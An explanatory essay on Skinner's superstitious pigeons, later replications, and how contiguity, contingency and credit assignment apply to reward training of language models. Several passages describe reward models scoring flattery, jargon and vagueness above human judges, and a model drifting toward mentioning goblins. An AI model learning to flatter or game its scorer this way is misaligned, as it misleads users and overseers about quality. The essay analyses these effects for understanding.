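# Superstitious conditioning and credit assignment over whole generated sequences

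## What is the difference between following a reward and earning it?

Superstitious conditioning is the supposed strengthening of a behaviour by rewards that follow it only by accident. The idea goes back to 1948, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment with hungry pigeons in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. A clock-driven hopper fed the pigeons whatever they did, yet they began circling the cage or tossing their heads between meals.

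Something similar can happen when training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem correctly and begins its solution with "Let's unpack this." A checking program looks only at the final number and awards a point. The training procedure then makes the model more likely to write the whole text again, including the opening phrase, even though the phrase didn't help solve the problem. After enough rounds, the model might begin most of its solutions that way.

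We can ask the same question about the head-tossing and the phrase. Did the habit grow because reward came with it, or because reward depended on it? The two are easy to confuse, partly because psychologists have used one word for both.

### Contiguity and contingency

Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence makes the behaviour before it more frequent. A rat presses a lever, gets a pellet, and then presses more often. The pellet arrives just after the press, and this closeness in time or sequence is called contiguity. It also would not have arrived without the press, and this dependence of the reward on the behaviour is called contingency. With a working lever the two always occur together, so nobody needs to ask which one matters. Skinner removed the contingency by delivering food by the clock, but the contiguity remained because some behaviour always came just before the food.

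Skinner did not put it that way. To call a reinforcement contingent on a response, Skinner wrote, "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response", which in today's vocabulary is a definition of contiguity. Compare Gallistel (2011), in *Contingency in Learning*, an encyclopedia entry, where contingency is the extent to which knowing about one event reduces uncertainty about another. (Even this is not quite dependence. If a bird tosses its head mostly when food is nearly due, an observer without a watch could use the tossing to predict the food, though the food would have come anyway.)

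For events that either happen or don't, psychologists have a standard measure of contingency, written ΔP:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behaviour}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no behaviour})$$

The contingency between a behaviour and a reward is the chance of reward when the behaviour occurs, minus the chance when it does not. As *Context and Time in Causal Learning* explains, the value runs from +1 to −1. At +1, reward always comes with the behaviour and never without it. At −1, the behaviour always prevents a reward that would otherwise come. At zero, the behaviour makes no difference to the chance of reward.

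Zero contingency can look a lot like a strong connection. Here are 1,000 invented solutions from the model with the pet phrase:

| | Correct (rewarded) | Wrong (not rewarded) | Total | Chance of reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the phrase | 720 | 80 | 800 | 0.9 |
| Without the phrase | 180 | 20 | 200 | 0.9 |

The phrase and the reward coincide 720 times because the model writes the phrase often and is usually right. ΔP is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so a solution is equally likely to be rewarded with or without the phrase. Four out of five rewarded solutions contain it, as do four out of five wrong ones, so anyone who read only the rewarded solutions would mistake it for a mark of success. A count of pairings uses only the 720. Calculating the contingency also requires the bottom row, which covers the solutions without the phrase, and these are the easiest cases to overlook.

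In 1968 the psychologist Robert Rescorla tested whether animals respond to the number of times two events are paired or to the contingency between them. He gave rats shocks, some of them during a two-minute signal. As Gallistel recounts it, Rescorla held the number of signal-and-shock pairings fixed and varied how often shocks came while the signal was off. When shocks never came without the signal, the rats reacted strongly to it, even if only one signal in ten brought a shock. As shocks without the signal became more common, the reaction weakened, and it disappeared once shock was as likely without the signal as with it, even though the number of pairings was the same. The experiment involved signals and shocks, so it does not by itself show what a pigeon learns about its own movements, although Gallistel argues that the question is the same in both settings.

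ΔP is hard to apply to a pigeon. The bottom row of the table requires a count of the occasions on which the behaviour did not occur, and a bird moving freely about a cage doesn't provide a definite number of those. Gallistel, Craig and Shahan (2013), in *Temporal contingency*, compare it to asking how many earthquakes London did not have last year. One can divide the session into intervals and call each one a trial, but then the answer depends on the length chosen. ΔP fits a language model better because each text is a separate trial that either contains the phrase or doesn't, and receives a score at the end.

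### How a model's text gets its score

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given the prompt (the input text) and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The whole output, including any reasoning before the answer, is the completion. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt gives different completions on different tries, some with the pet phrase and some without, some right and some wrong. Training by reward relies on this variation. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it raises the likelihood of behaviours "that are correlated with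 correct answers". The word "correlated" is accurate, because a behaviour can accompany correct answers without helping to produce them.

The score usually comes from one of two sources. One is a verifier, a program that checks something definite, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends verifiers wherever the task allows, because the same text always gets the same score and a developer can work out exactly what the training encourages. A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't score style, so "Let's unpack this" can affect the score only indirectly, by changing what the model writes afterwards. This can happen because every token becomes part of the input for the next one.

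Most writing has no final answer to check. For such tasks developers use a reward model, which is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and completion. Lambert describes the usual way of making one. People look at two completions of the same prompt and pick the better. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, so that they predict the picks:

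$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead for A means the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The training uses only people's choices, not their reasons. If the chosen answers happen to be longer or have more bullet points, those features help predict the choices, and the scores can come to depend on them.

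Either way, the whole completion usually gets one score. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts completions at roughly 500 tokens for school-level word problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. A single "correct" doesn't show which of those tokens earned it. Working out which of many earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for an outcome is called credit assignment, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it an active research problem for this kind of training. Common methods don't try to solve it. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), for instance, gives every token in a completion the same credit, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter texts.

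Psychologists arrived at the same problem. Gallistel describes credit assignment as "the contingency problem seen from the other end". An experimenter starts with a behaviour and asks whether reward depends on it, while the learner starts with a reward and has to work out which part of what it just did the reward depended on.

### Cause, companion or coincidence

An incidental feature is a property of a response or a text that the reward does not require. The food would come without the head-toss, and a solution can be correct without the phrase. Such a feature can occur alongside reward for three different reasons, and ΔP alone does not always distinguish them.

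A feature of a text may cause a higher reward. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to texts that contain "Let's unpack this." If we delete only that phrase, the score drops.

The feature may also occur alongside something else that causes reward. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones, and it uses the phrase on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, but the phrase has no effect on whether it gets them right. Over 1,000 problems, 420 of the 500 solutions with the phrase are correct, against 255 of the 500 without it. ΔP is therefore 0.84 − 0.51 = 0.33, a substantial positive contingency. Comparing only completions of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but it would not help if the model tended to write the phrase in the same attempts where it checked its arithmetic.

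Finally, the feature may coincide with reward by chance. If four of eight completions of one problem are correct and four contain the phrase, with no connection between the two, the phrase can fall among the eight in 70 ways. In 17 of them, or about a quarter, at least three of the four completions with the phrase are correct, and the measured ΔP is +0.5 or more. In another 17 it is −0.5 or less. Over many problems, ΔP settles towards zero, unlike that of a companion, whose association with reward persists as data accumulates.

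Collecting more data of the same kind can't show whether a feature causes the reward or only accompanies it. You have to change the feature and hold the rest fixed. *RATE* (2024) introduced a way to do this for reward models, in which a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute and leave the rest as it was. The language model then rewrites the result to change the attribute back, so that both versions in the comparison have been rewritten. *RATE* found that simply comparing texts that have the attribute with texts that lack it gives substantially biased estimates of what a reward model rewards. However, a rewrite never changes exactly one thing, and whether it came close enough is a matter of judgement.

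A feature can raise a text's score from the reward model without making the text better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the expected *true* reward does not vary with it when the prompt and all the other measured features are held fixed. True reward here means the quality that the designers want, as opposed to the reward model's score. Lamparth and colleagues point out that human preference data may not be enough to tell a spurious feature from a relevant one, so a reward model trained on such data can easily end up rewarding both.

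There is good evidence that reward models favor some features of an answer more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the scores of four reward models with the majority vote of human judges on 100 pairs for each feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human approval (−0.12) and positively with the scores of a strong reward model (+0.36). For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The models' training data favored these features only slightly. When only one answer had jargon, for example, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time. Human judges liked lists nearly as much as the reward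 models did, however, and it is not obvious that a feature readers like should count as irrelevant to quality.

The intentions behind a score make no difference to a model in training. If the scorer gives more for jargon, then reward is contingent on jargon, because the same answer without it would have scored lower. A model that drifts into jargon has therefore learned a real dependence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a score meant to encourage a playful personality turned out to favour answers that mentioned goblins. If the company's account is right, the model was more like a rat pressing a lever that delivers food than like Skinner's pigeons, whose movements had no effect on when food arrived.

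## What did Skinner's pigeons do, and how did he explain it?

Skinner kept each pigeon hungry, at 75% of its weight when well fed, and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds a timer swung a food hopper into reach and held it there for five seconds. Nothing the bird did affected when the food came.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on how often they occurred. One bird walked counter-clockwise around the cage, making two or three turns between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung the head and body like a pendulum, sharply one way and more slowly back, and sometimes took a few steps along with the swing. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner saw no clear habit in the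 other two. None of these habits had been noticeable while the birds were getting used to the cage, before the regular feeding began. Apart from the bird that circled, each one nearly always performed in the same part of the cage. The birds typically repeated their movements five or six times in 15 seconds.

### The bird that hopped

Skinner gave the most detail about a bird that he fed once a minute. Its habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and became more energetic until the bird turned its whole body and took a step or two. After many hours the habit was mainly a hop from the right foot to the left, with the head and body still turning left. Skinner recorded the hops mechanically by standing the bird on a tambour, a shallow drum that closed an electric contact at each hop. After eating, the bird paused for 10 to 20 seconds, then hopped rapidly until the next meal. The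 record looked just like that of a pigeon that has to work for periodic food.

Skinner then turned off the clock, and the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the behaviour died out. Psychologists call this gradual fading of a learned behaviour after the reward stops extinction. When feeding resumed, the first meal had a slight effect on the hopping, the second had a larger one, and the rate climbed smoothly to its old level. Skinner extinguished the hop again and restarted the clock, but this time the bird began walking about the cage and never went back to hopping.

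This switch is the paper's best evidence that the ritual arose by accident, because the same bird in the same cage picked up a different habit the second time. The earlier return of the hop is harder to interpret. If food strengthens whatever comes just before it, the bird had to hop just before a meal for the hopping to recover. Yet it had hardly hopped in the 20 minutes before the meals resumed, and Skinner does not say whether it hopped just before the first one. If it didn't, the food revived the hopping without coming right after a hop.

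### From accident to habit

Skinner explained the pigeons' behavior as operant conditioning, or learning by reinforcement. A pigeon is always doing something when the hopper appears. Suppose it happens to be turning left. The food makes it somewhat more likely to turn left again over the next few seconds. If the next meal arrives before this tendency wears off, it is more likely than before to coincide with a left turn. A second pairing strengthens the habit further and makes a third more likely. Skinner granted that many turns bring no food and that some meals arrive while the bird is doing something else, but he thought the habit would still grow on balance.

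Skinner gave no formula, but a simple game of chance works in much the same way. An urn holds five balls of different colours, one for each thing a pigeon might be doing when food arrives. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds five more of the same colour. Six of the ten balls are now that colour, so it has a 60% chance of being drawn next. If it is, its share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. The chance that the first three draws all have the same colour is therefore 0.6 × 0.73, or 44%. It would be 4% if the player put each ball back without adding more.

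So an urn that starts out perfectly balanced can soon become lopsided. Luck decides which colour gets ahead, and a second urn will usually tilt towards a different one, just as Skinner's birds acquired different rituals. But no colour has an advantage over the others. Averaged over many urns, each one's share stays at one in five, however lopsided the individual urns become. (The game leaves out extinction. In Skinner's account a habit also loses some strength whenever the bird performs it and no food comes.)

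The explanation implies that short gaps between meals should work better than long ones, for two reasons Skinner gave. The first is that a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal. A hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew would mostly show the bird near the hopper, facing the wall or turning to one side, while a hundred taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage, doing many different things. So the sooner the next meal comes, the more likely it is to follow the same act as the last one did. The second is that a long gap leaves time for more unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit. Skinner reported that 15 seconds was very effective and one minute much less so, though he could lengthen the gap once a habit had formed. One bird kept responding at a high rate with two minutes between meals.

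Near the end of the paper, Skinner qualified the claim that reward had no connection with behaviour. If pigeons go through roughly the same routine after every meal, food delivered every 15 seconds will tend to follow the part of the routine that falls at 15 seconds. Skinner described this as "in effect basing our reinforcement upon a limited set of responses". An act the birds perform only in the first few seconds after eating will never come just before food. Once a meal has strengthened one act, the set of responses narrows further.

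The act still has no effect on the food. It accompanies food because both tend to come at the same point in the interval, much as the pet phrase accompanied correct answers because the problems were easy. The concession also fits awkwardly with the hundred photographs. If behaviour varies most late in the interval, few acts can be reliably common at 15 seconds, and the timing does little to narrow down which act will accompany the food.

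Psychologists now usually call the supposed process adventitious reinforcement. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, cites a 1960 book by Murray Sidman for the term. Skinner came to regard it as a hazard of learning quickly. A species that can change its behaviour after a single reward "is vulnerable to adventitious reinforcement", he wrote in a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 6*. An animal that needed fifty pairings before it changed would seldom learn from a coincidence, but it would also be slow to learn what really produces the food.

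Skinner thought people behaved similarly, and compared the pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck and to a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after releasing the ball. The bowler's twist resembles movements that do steer a ball, but Skinner saw no such source for the pigeons' rituals, because they varied so much from bird to bird. He said he was still investigating whether pigeons have unlearned behaviour suited to producing particular effects.

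### What the 1948 report leaves out

The paper is only five pages long, and Steele lists much that it omits, including the number of sessions, the method for identifying responses and how their rates changed. Nearly all the evidence is verbal description. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that the only quantitative record came from the hopping bird. The agreement between the two observers shows that they could recognise a ritual once somebody had picked it out, but not how Skinner decided which of a bird's many movements was the ritual.

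The most serious gap in the paper is that it rarely reports what each bird was doing when food arrived, although Skinner's explanation depends on this. A bird that circled right after eating and then stood waiting by the hopper would still have made "two or three turns between reinforcements". Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the study and recorded behaviour second by second. In *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), they noted that it is not always clear whether Skinner was watching acts that came just before food or acts from earlier in the interval. The hopping bird is an exception, since it continued until the food came. For the others, the paper doesn't report how often food followed the ritual, so readers can't check whether the accidental pairings took place.

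### Accidental control by a light

In 1957 W. H. Morse and Skinner described a second type of superstition, in which the behaviour does produce food but accident affects when the animal does it. Cuellar's 1972 master's thesis, *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, repeated the experiment with changes and describes the original. A pigeon pecked an orange disc, and its pecks produced food at irregular times, about once every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour the disc turned blue for four minutes. The colour was unrelated to when food was available, but the rate of pecking came to depend on it. In some cases the rate dropped to a low level during the blue light, which Morse and Skinner called a negative superstition. In others it was consistently higher than usual, which they called a positive superstition.

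Meals were so rare that luck could easily have made blue seem better or worse than orange. Over ten blue periods, or 40 minutes, a bird that pecked steadily would earn 1.3 meals on average. If meals become available at random moments, it would have about a 26% chance of earning none and a 15% chance of earning three or more. A bird that earned none would have some reason to slow down when the disc turned blue, while one that earned three or more would have some reason to speed up. The counterpart in a language model would be a habit tied to a type of prompt, such as using a phrase only in poems because a few highly scored poems happened to contain it.

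Cuellar tried the procedure on two pigeons, with food about once a minute and a red light lasting 30 seconds or a minute. Both birds pecked faster than usual during the light at some stages of the experiment and slower at others. The direction was fairly stable in one bird but switched back and forth in the other. Cuellar attributed the faster pecking to runs of frequent food while the light was on. He attributed the slower pecking mostly to food that followed, and so preserved, the birds' first hesitant reaction to the light. Either explanation may be right, but an account that can explain a change in both directions after the fact is hard to test. Another possible explanation is that the coloured lights in studies like these affected pecking directly, through their own pairing with food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that lighting a disc shortly before food arrives can be enough to make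 pigeons peck it, even if pecking has no effect on the food.

### The idle details of a working peck

In 1966, Richard Herrnstein extended the idea to the details of a response that an experimenter deliberately rewards. As Cuellar summarises the argument, the equipment in a pigeon experiment requires only that a peck land in a certain place with a certain force. The peck's duration, the style of the movement and the time before the next peck don't matter. But every effective peck has some duration and style, and these are as close in time to the food as the place and force are. If that closeness strengthens behaviour, food should strengthen all of these features. Two pigeons could then hit the same disc equally hard but develop recognisably different ways of pecking.

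Charles Ferster and Skinner had already seen a simpler case, which Cuellar also recounts. One of their birds got into the habit of pecking the panel beside the disc before the disc itself. The first peck achieved nothing and lowered the bird's overall rate, but the sequence persisted for a long time. Other birds swung their heads back and forth near the disc because, during training, the experimenter had delivered food slightly too soon, as the head was moving past.

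Herrnstein also noticed that head-bobbing and pecking, which Skinner had reported as rituals, are typical pigeon behaviour. He suggested that accidental rewards exaggerate whatever a bird already does most. He and Morse tested this by first making pecking dominant. They trained a pigeon to peck a disc for food that became available every 11 seconds, then after nine sessions gave the food every 11 seconds whether the bird pecked or not. Cuellar reports that pecking declined slightly over 21 daily sessions but remained substantial. This fits the idea that accidental pairings can keep a habit going, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in many experiments of this kind, pecking fell once food no longer depended on it, often to almost nothing.

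A model rewarded for a correct answer that includes an idle phrase is closer to Herrnstein's argument about details than to Skinner's free food. The checking program requires the right number, much as the equipment requires a hit on the disc. The reward goes to the whole completion, including a phrase like "Let's unpack this", just as the pigeon's reward follows the whole peck, whether long or short. Nothing Skinner's original birds did affected whether they got food, so they are more like a model trained on random rewards that don't depend on its text.

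The part of a behavior that produces food also affects what can happen to the part that doesn't. When food arrives whatever the bird does, the ritual can drift or disappear without the bird losing any food, as the hop did when walking replaced it. A pigeon that has to hit the disc loses meals if it stops pecking. The requirement keeps it pecking, and food keeps following whatever style of peck it has. Similarly, a model that solves most problems correctly will keep getting points for solutions that contain the phrase, as long as it keeps writing the phrase.

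The comparison is still imperfect, because a peck must have some duration, whereas a solution doesn't need the phrase at all. The bird that pecked the panel first is therefore probably a closer match than Herrnstein's own examples. The difference in timing is larger. A pigeon's useless peck comes a moment before the food, and experiments with delayed rewards generally find that a reward becomes less effective as the delay grows. The phrase may come thousands of tokens before the score, but GRPO still gives it exactly as much credit as the final number.

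## What did Staddon and Simmelhag see that Skinner had not?

In the late 1960s Virginia Simmelhag, a master's student at the University of Toronto, watched pigeons through a window and pressed buttons to record what they did from one meal to the next. Skinner's paper contains no such record. Staddon and Simmelhag published the results in 1971 together with a new theory of learning, and the article became Staddon's most cited work (Steele, 2019).

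### A second-by-second record

The experimenters kept six pigeons at 80% of their normal weight. Four of the birds got free food, which came whatever they did. The food came every 12 seconds on one schedule, and after gaps of 3 to 21 seconds, averaging about 8, on the other. Each bird had at least 26 daily sessions on one schedule before switching to the other. Each feeding gave two seconds' access to grain, and a session ended after 64 feedings.

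Two of these four birds then had to peck a lit disc to get food, and a peck produced food only if at least 12 seconds had passed since the last meal. Two more birds worked under this rule without first going through the free-food schedules, so their behaviour could show how a real requirement changes what birds do.

Before feeding began, the experimenters listed the activities they saw the birds perform in the empty cage, and they revised the list as new behaviour appeared. The final list had 16 entries, including preening, flapping the wings, turning a quarter circle, and putting the head into the food magazine, the opening where the grain appears. They used the button presses to calculate how likely each activity was in each second after a meal. Simmelhag did all the scoring, which kept the categories consistent but made them depend on one person's judgement.

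Every bird settled into a two-part routine. Soon after eating, it performed what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, such as pecking the floor, turning quarter circles, flapping its wings, or wandering about with its beak against the ceiling. These differed a good deal from bird to bird. Later in the interval, the bird began its terminal response, a single activity that it usually kept up until the food came. With meals every 12 seconds, the terminal response began six to eight seconds after the previous meal. On the varied schedule, where the next meal might come after only three seconds, it began after about two seconds.

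All four free-food birds eventually had the same terminal response. They pecked at the wall that held the magazine, although the exact spot varied.

| Bird | Earlier experiments? | Free-food schedules, in order | When wall pecking first appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | Yes | Every 12 s (26 sessions), then varied (111) | First session |
| 29 | Yes | Varied (26), then every 12 s (109) | Twelfth session after the switch |
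| 47 | No | Varied (36), then every 12 s (36) | Twenty-eighth session |
| 49 | No | Every 12 s (37), then varied (36) | Eighth session |

Bird 29 was the exception for a long time. Throughout its sessions on the varied schedule, its terminal response was putting its head in the magazine. It continued this for a while after the switch to food at regular intervals, then began pecking, and the old response moved earlier in the interval. Staddon and Simmelhag called the old response metastable, meaning that it looked permanent until a change of schedule dislodged it. Pecking then remained the bird's terminal response for more than 90 sessions. None of the four birds gave up pecking once it had started. Past training can't fully explain the pecking, because Birds 47 and 49 had never been in an experiment.

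The routines were also very orderly. By the end of training, a bird might skip an activity but never performed one out of sequence, and its behaviour varied most just after a meal and least in the last few seconds before the next. Skinner had supposed the opposite, that a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal. That may be true of untrained birds. In the first three sessions, Simmelhag's birds repeated and reversed their activities, and three of the four had no single terminal response.

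The timing of the birds' behavior closely followed the chance of food. The two longest gaps on the varied schedule were 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would get nothing until the twenty-first. At about 14 or 15 seconds, Bird 47 pecked less and briefly went back to turning quarter circles, although nothing in the cage had changed except the chance of food.

Requiring pigeons to peck for food changed their behavior little. Bird 47's routine stayed almost the same when it went straight from free food every 12 seconds to having to peck for it. Many of its pecks at the disc were too weak to operate the switch. The two birds that had never been on the free-food schedules showed a similar division between interim activities and a terminal response. Staddon and Simmelhag found no sign that birds pecked more when food depended on pecking. They suggested that the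 requirement mainly determines where a pigeon pecks.

This suggestion may help explain why pecking seemed to decline in Herrnstein and Morse's experiment when the food became free. A switch behind a disc counts only pecks that land on the disc, so if a bird starts pecking the wall instead, the equipment will register a decline even though the bird is pecking as much as before. Staddon and Simmelhag granted that if they had counted only pecks at a comparable patch of wall, they too would have recorded fewer pecks when the food was free.

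### The habit that food did not preserve

In the early sessions, three of the four birds given free food put their heads in the magazine more often, and for longer, than they did anything else. This was also what they most often did just before food arrived. If food strengthens whatever behavior it follows, the habit should have grown stronger. Instead, it disappeared abruptly, and the birds pecked at the wall.

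Bird 49 is the clearest case. Steele reports that in the first seven sessions the bird had its head in the magazine for more than 90% of the last two seconds before food. Those sessions contained 448 meals, so it must have been in this position for roughly 400 of them. It did not peck at the wall until the eighth session, and pecking was then its main activity before food for the next 29.

Skinner's account makes such a takeover very unlikely. Suppose the urn again starts with five balls of different colours, and each meal adds five balls of the colour that stands for what the bird was doing. If 400 of the first 448 meals add the same colour, that colour has 2,001 of the 2,245 balls. A colour that has never come up still has only its original ball, so its chance of being drawn next is 1 in 2,245, and a single draw would raise its share only to 6 in 2,250.

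Skinner's account does not seem to explain why pecking at the wall replaced waiting with the head in the magazine, even if we add extinction, which the urn leaves out. Repeating an act without reward should weaken it, so a bird that waits with its head in an empty magazine should lose the habit. But the same applies to a bird that pecks at the wall for several seconds before each meal, and some birds kept pecking for months. The grain was also available for only two seconds, so a bird whose head was already in the magazine could probably eat for longer than one that was pecking the wall.

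Accidental pairings with food may still have helped maintain the pecking once it began, because food then followed it regularly. But they don't explain how pecking, which had not yet been paired with food, displaced a behavior that had been paired with it hundreds of times.

A more elaborate rule based on contiguity might explain it. Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, modelled an animal in which every possible act has a strength $V$, and the strongest act at any moment is the one the animal performs. From one moment to the next, the strength of each act changes as follows:

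$$V_{\text{next}} = aV + (1-a)\varepsilon + bV$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew for each act. The number $a$ measures how well an act keeps its strength over time, and $b$ measures how much a reward excites it. The last term applies only when a reward arrives, and it strengthens every act the animal might perform. If the acts are otherwise alike, the one the animal is performing gains the most, because it is already the strongest.

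In one simulation, three ordinary acts had $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.2$. A fourth act had $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.04$, so rewards excited it less but it kept its strength much longer. Staddon and Zhang rewarded one of the ordinary acts every time it occurred. That act dominated at first, but the persistent one overtook it, even though no reward ever came just after the persistent act.

The reason is clearest when a reward arrives at every step. The average strength of an act then settles at $0.5(1-a)/(1-a-b)$, which is 0.79 for an ordinary act and 2.5 for the persistent one. The ordinary act approaches its level within a few steps, while the persistent act takes hundreds. If pecking is a persistent act for pigeons, it could displace another habit in much the same way.

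So the disappearance of the first habit counts against the simple rule that food strengthens mainly what it follows, but not against every rule based on timing. But the model gives Skinner little support. When all the acts were identical and a reward came at every step, one act dominated for a long stretch and then gave way to another. Rewarding only half the steps made these stretches much shorter. In the published experiments, most moments bring no food, so Staddon and Zhang judged Skinner's process "unlikely to be responsible" for the pigeons' rituals.

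### Why pecking?

Pigeons peck at grain, and expecting grain may be enough to make them peck, whether reward depends on the pecking or merely accompanies it. Psychologists call this stimulus substitution. An animal responds to a signal for food much as it responds to the food itself, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated at a signal. When food comes every 12 seconds, the signal is the time since the last meal. On this account, a pigeon pecks late in the interval because food is near, and would do so even if no meal had ever followed a peck.

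Staddon and Simmelhag thought stimulus substitution described most of their results, but as Timberlake and Lucas (1985) later pointed out, they did not think it could explain everything. Bird 29, for example, had kept its head in the magazine for weeks, though Staddon and Simmelhag allowed that this too might be a response to food, since a pigeon puts its head there to eat. Skinner and others had seen pigeons keep up habits other than pecking for long periods. Howard Rachlin had got pigeons to peck a lit disc by reducing electric shock instead of giving food, and it isn't clear that relief from shock naturally makes a pigeon peck. Simple substitution also doesn't explain why the birds pecked at the wall rather than the feeder.

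Two chickens trained by Keller and Marian Breland show why Staddon and Simmelhag wanted a broader idea than stimulus substitution. One had learned to shoot a ball at a target for food, and it began pecking at the ball, which fits stimulus substitution. The other had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds before it was fed, and it began scratching vigorously at the floor, which is how chickens find food but does not look like eating. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that a signal for food puts an animal into a state in which food-related acts become likely, and that the animal's surroundings and history help determine which one occurs.

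The interim activities need a different explanation, because food rarely followed them. Staddon and Simmelhag compared them to excessive drinking in rats. A rat that gets small amounts of food at intervals will drink far more water than it needs, mostly just after eating, and will even work to get the water. John Falk, who studied this behaviour in detail, concluded that neither a shortage of water nor accidental reinforcement could account for it. Staddon and Simmelhag tentatively suggested that when food is unlikely, an animal turns to its other needs. In the wild, this would stop it from wasting time where there is nothing to eat. On this account, a pigeon in a bare cage has no way to meet those needs, so it circles or flaps its wings. Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment did not test this hypothesis.

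In Staddon and Simmelhag's experience, interim activities were often more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training, when birds might jump in the air or make peculiar movements of the head and limbs. Turning was one of the most common interim activities, so the circling pigeon in Skinner's 1948 report may well have stopped turning some seconds before its food came, in which case contiguity could not have produced the circling.

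### Variation first, then elimination

Staddon and Simmelhag built a general theory on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection works on the differences between animals that inheritance supplies, and animals less suited to their conditions leave fewer descendants. They argued that reward likewise acts on behaviour it did not create. What they called principles of variation determine what an animal does before any reward has had an effect. These include its experience in similar situations, its tendency to treat a signal for food like food, its curiosity about new things, and the habits typical of its species. Reward then removes the acts that are less closely correlated with it.

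Unlike Skinner, Staddon and Simmelhag held that reward only eliminates acts, rather than strengthening them. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, clawing at a loop of wire. A cat would scratch the walls, paw at the door and mew before it happened to work the latch, and over many trials it escaped faster. In *Reward and Punishment*, a chapter of a later textbook, Staddon stressed that the useless acts dropped out, though one can also say that escaping strengthened the right act. He compared this to Michelangelo's supposed remark that sculpture is easy because you just take away all the marble that isn't the statue.

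An experiment of this kind probably cannot decide between the two descriptions. If clawing the loop rises from a tenth of the cat's activity to nine-tenths, everything else must shrink to a tenth, whichever change is the cause. Staddon and Simmelhag admitted that their principle was closer to a definition than to a finding, because their observations were consistent with either strengthening or suppression. They preferred elimination mainly because it made the theory simpler and closer to biology.

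The theory does fit some other facts. When rewards stop, behaviour usually becomes more varied, just as an organ that has lost its use tends to vary more from one animal to another. Staddon and Simmelhag had also often seen pigeons return to behaviours from earlier training when the most recent one was no longer rewarded. If reward had been suppressing the alternatives, they should reappear when it stops.

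The theory also undermines Skinner's argument that superstition is a hazard of learning quickly. Staddon and Simmelhag replied that Skinner was assuming an act seldom recurs without reward. If a pigeon tends to repeat an act 20 times in a row anyway, there is plenty of opportunity for accidental pairings even if the bird needs ten rewards to learn. A superstition may therefore be better evidence of how persistent the act already was than of how fast the animal learns.

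### The white mice

The evolutionary analogy also gave Staddon and Simmelhag an argument against adventitious reinforcement. If someone breeds white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour, the descendants will be white. It would be absurd to credit "accidental selection" for this, because the mice were white to begin with. Likewise, when food comes regardless of behaviour, the experimenter isn't selecting anything, so whatever the pigeons end up doing must come from the pigeons themselves.

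The mouse argument depends on its starting point. In a small colony of mixed colours, one colour can take over through genetic drift, because some mice happen to leave more offspring than others. Skinner's account resembles drift, except that each lucky pairing of behaviour and reward makes the next more likely. Accidents may therefore still shape behaviour, but the mouse argument shows that one should find out what the animal would have done anyway before crediting an accident.

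The two accounts predict different results for a group of birds. If accidents decide which act becomes a habit, different birds should develop different habits. With five equally likely acts, all four free-food birds would settle on the same act in only one experiment out of 125. All four ended up pecking, which looks more like the case of the white mice. Skinner's birds had a variety of rituals, which looks more like drift. But the interim activities in the 1971 study also varied between birds, and if those were what Skinner saw, the variety is not evidence for accidental reinforcement.

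The same caution applies to a language model that often writes "Let's unpack this." If the phrase appeared in 80% of the model's solutions before any training by reward and still appears in 80% afterwards, there is no increase to attribute to reward. Only a change from the starting rate needs to be explained by reward, and even then the earlier training determined which phrases were common enough for rewards to follow them.

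### Could a pigeon tell the difference?

Staddon and Simmelhag also argued that if accidental rewards can maintain a habit for weeks, the animal must fail all that time to notice that its behaviour makes no difference. They found this implausible because animals routinely distinguish what they cause from what they don't. When you turn your head, for example, the image on your retina sweeps sideways, but you don't see the room spin. An animal that can make such corrections ought to be able to tell a real connection between its behaviour and food from a coincidence.

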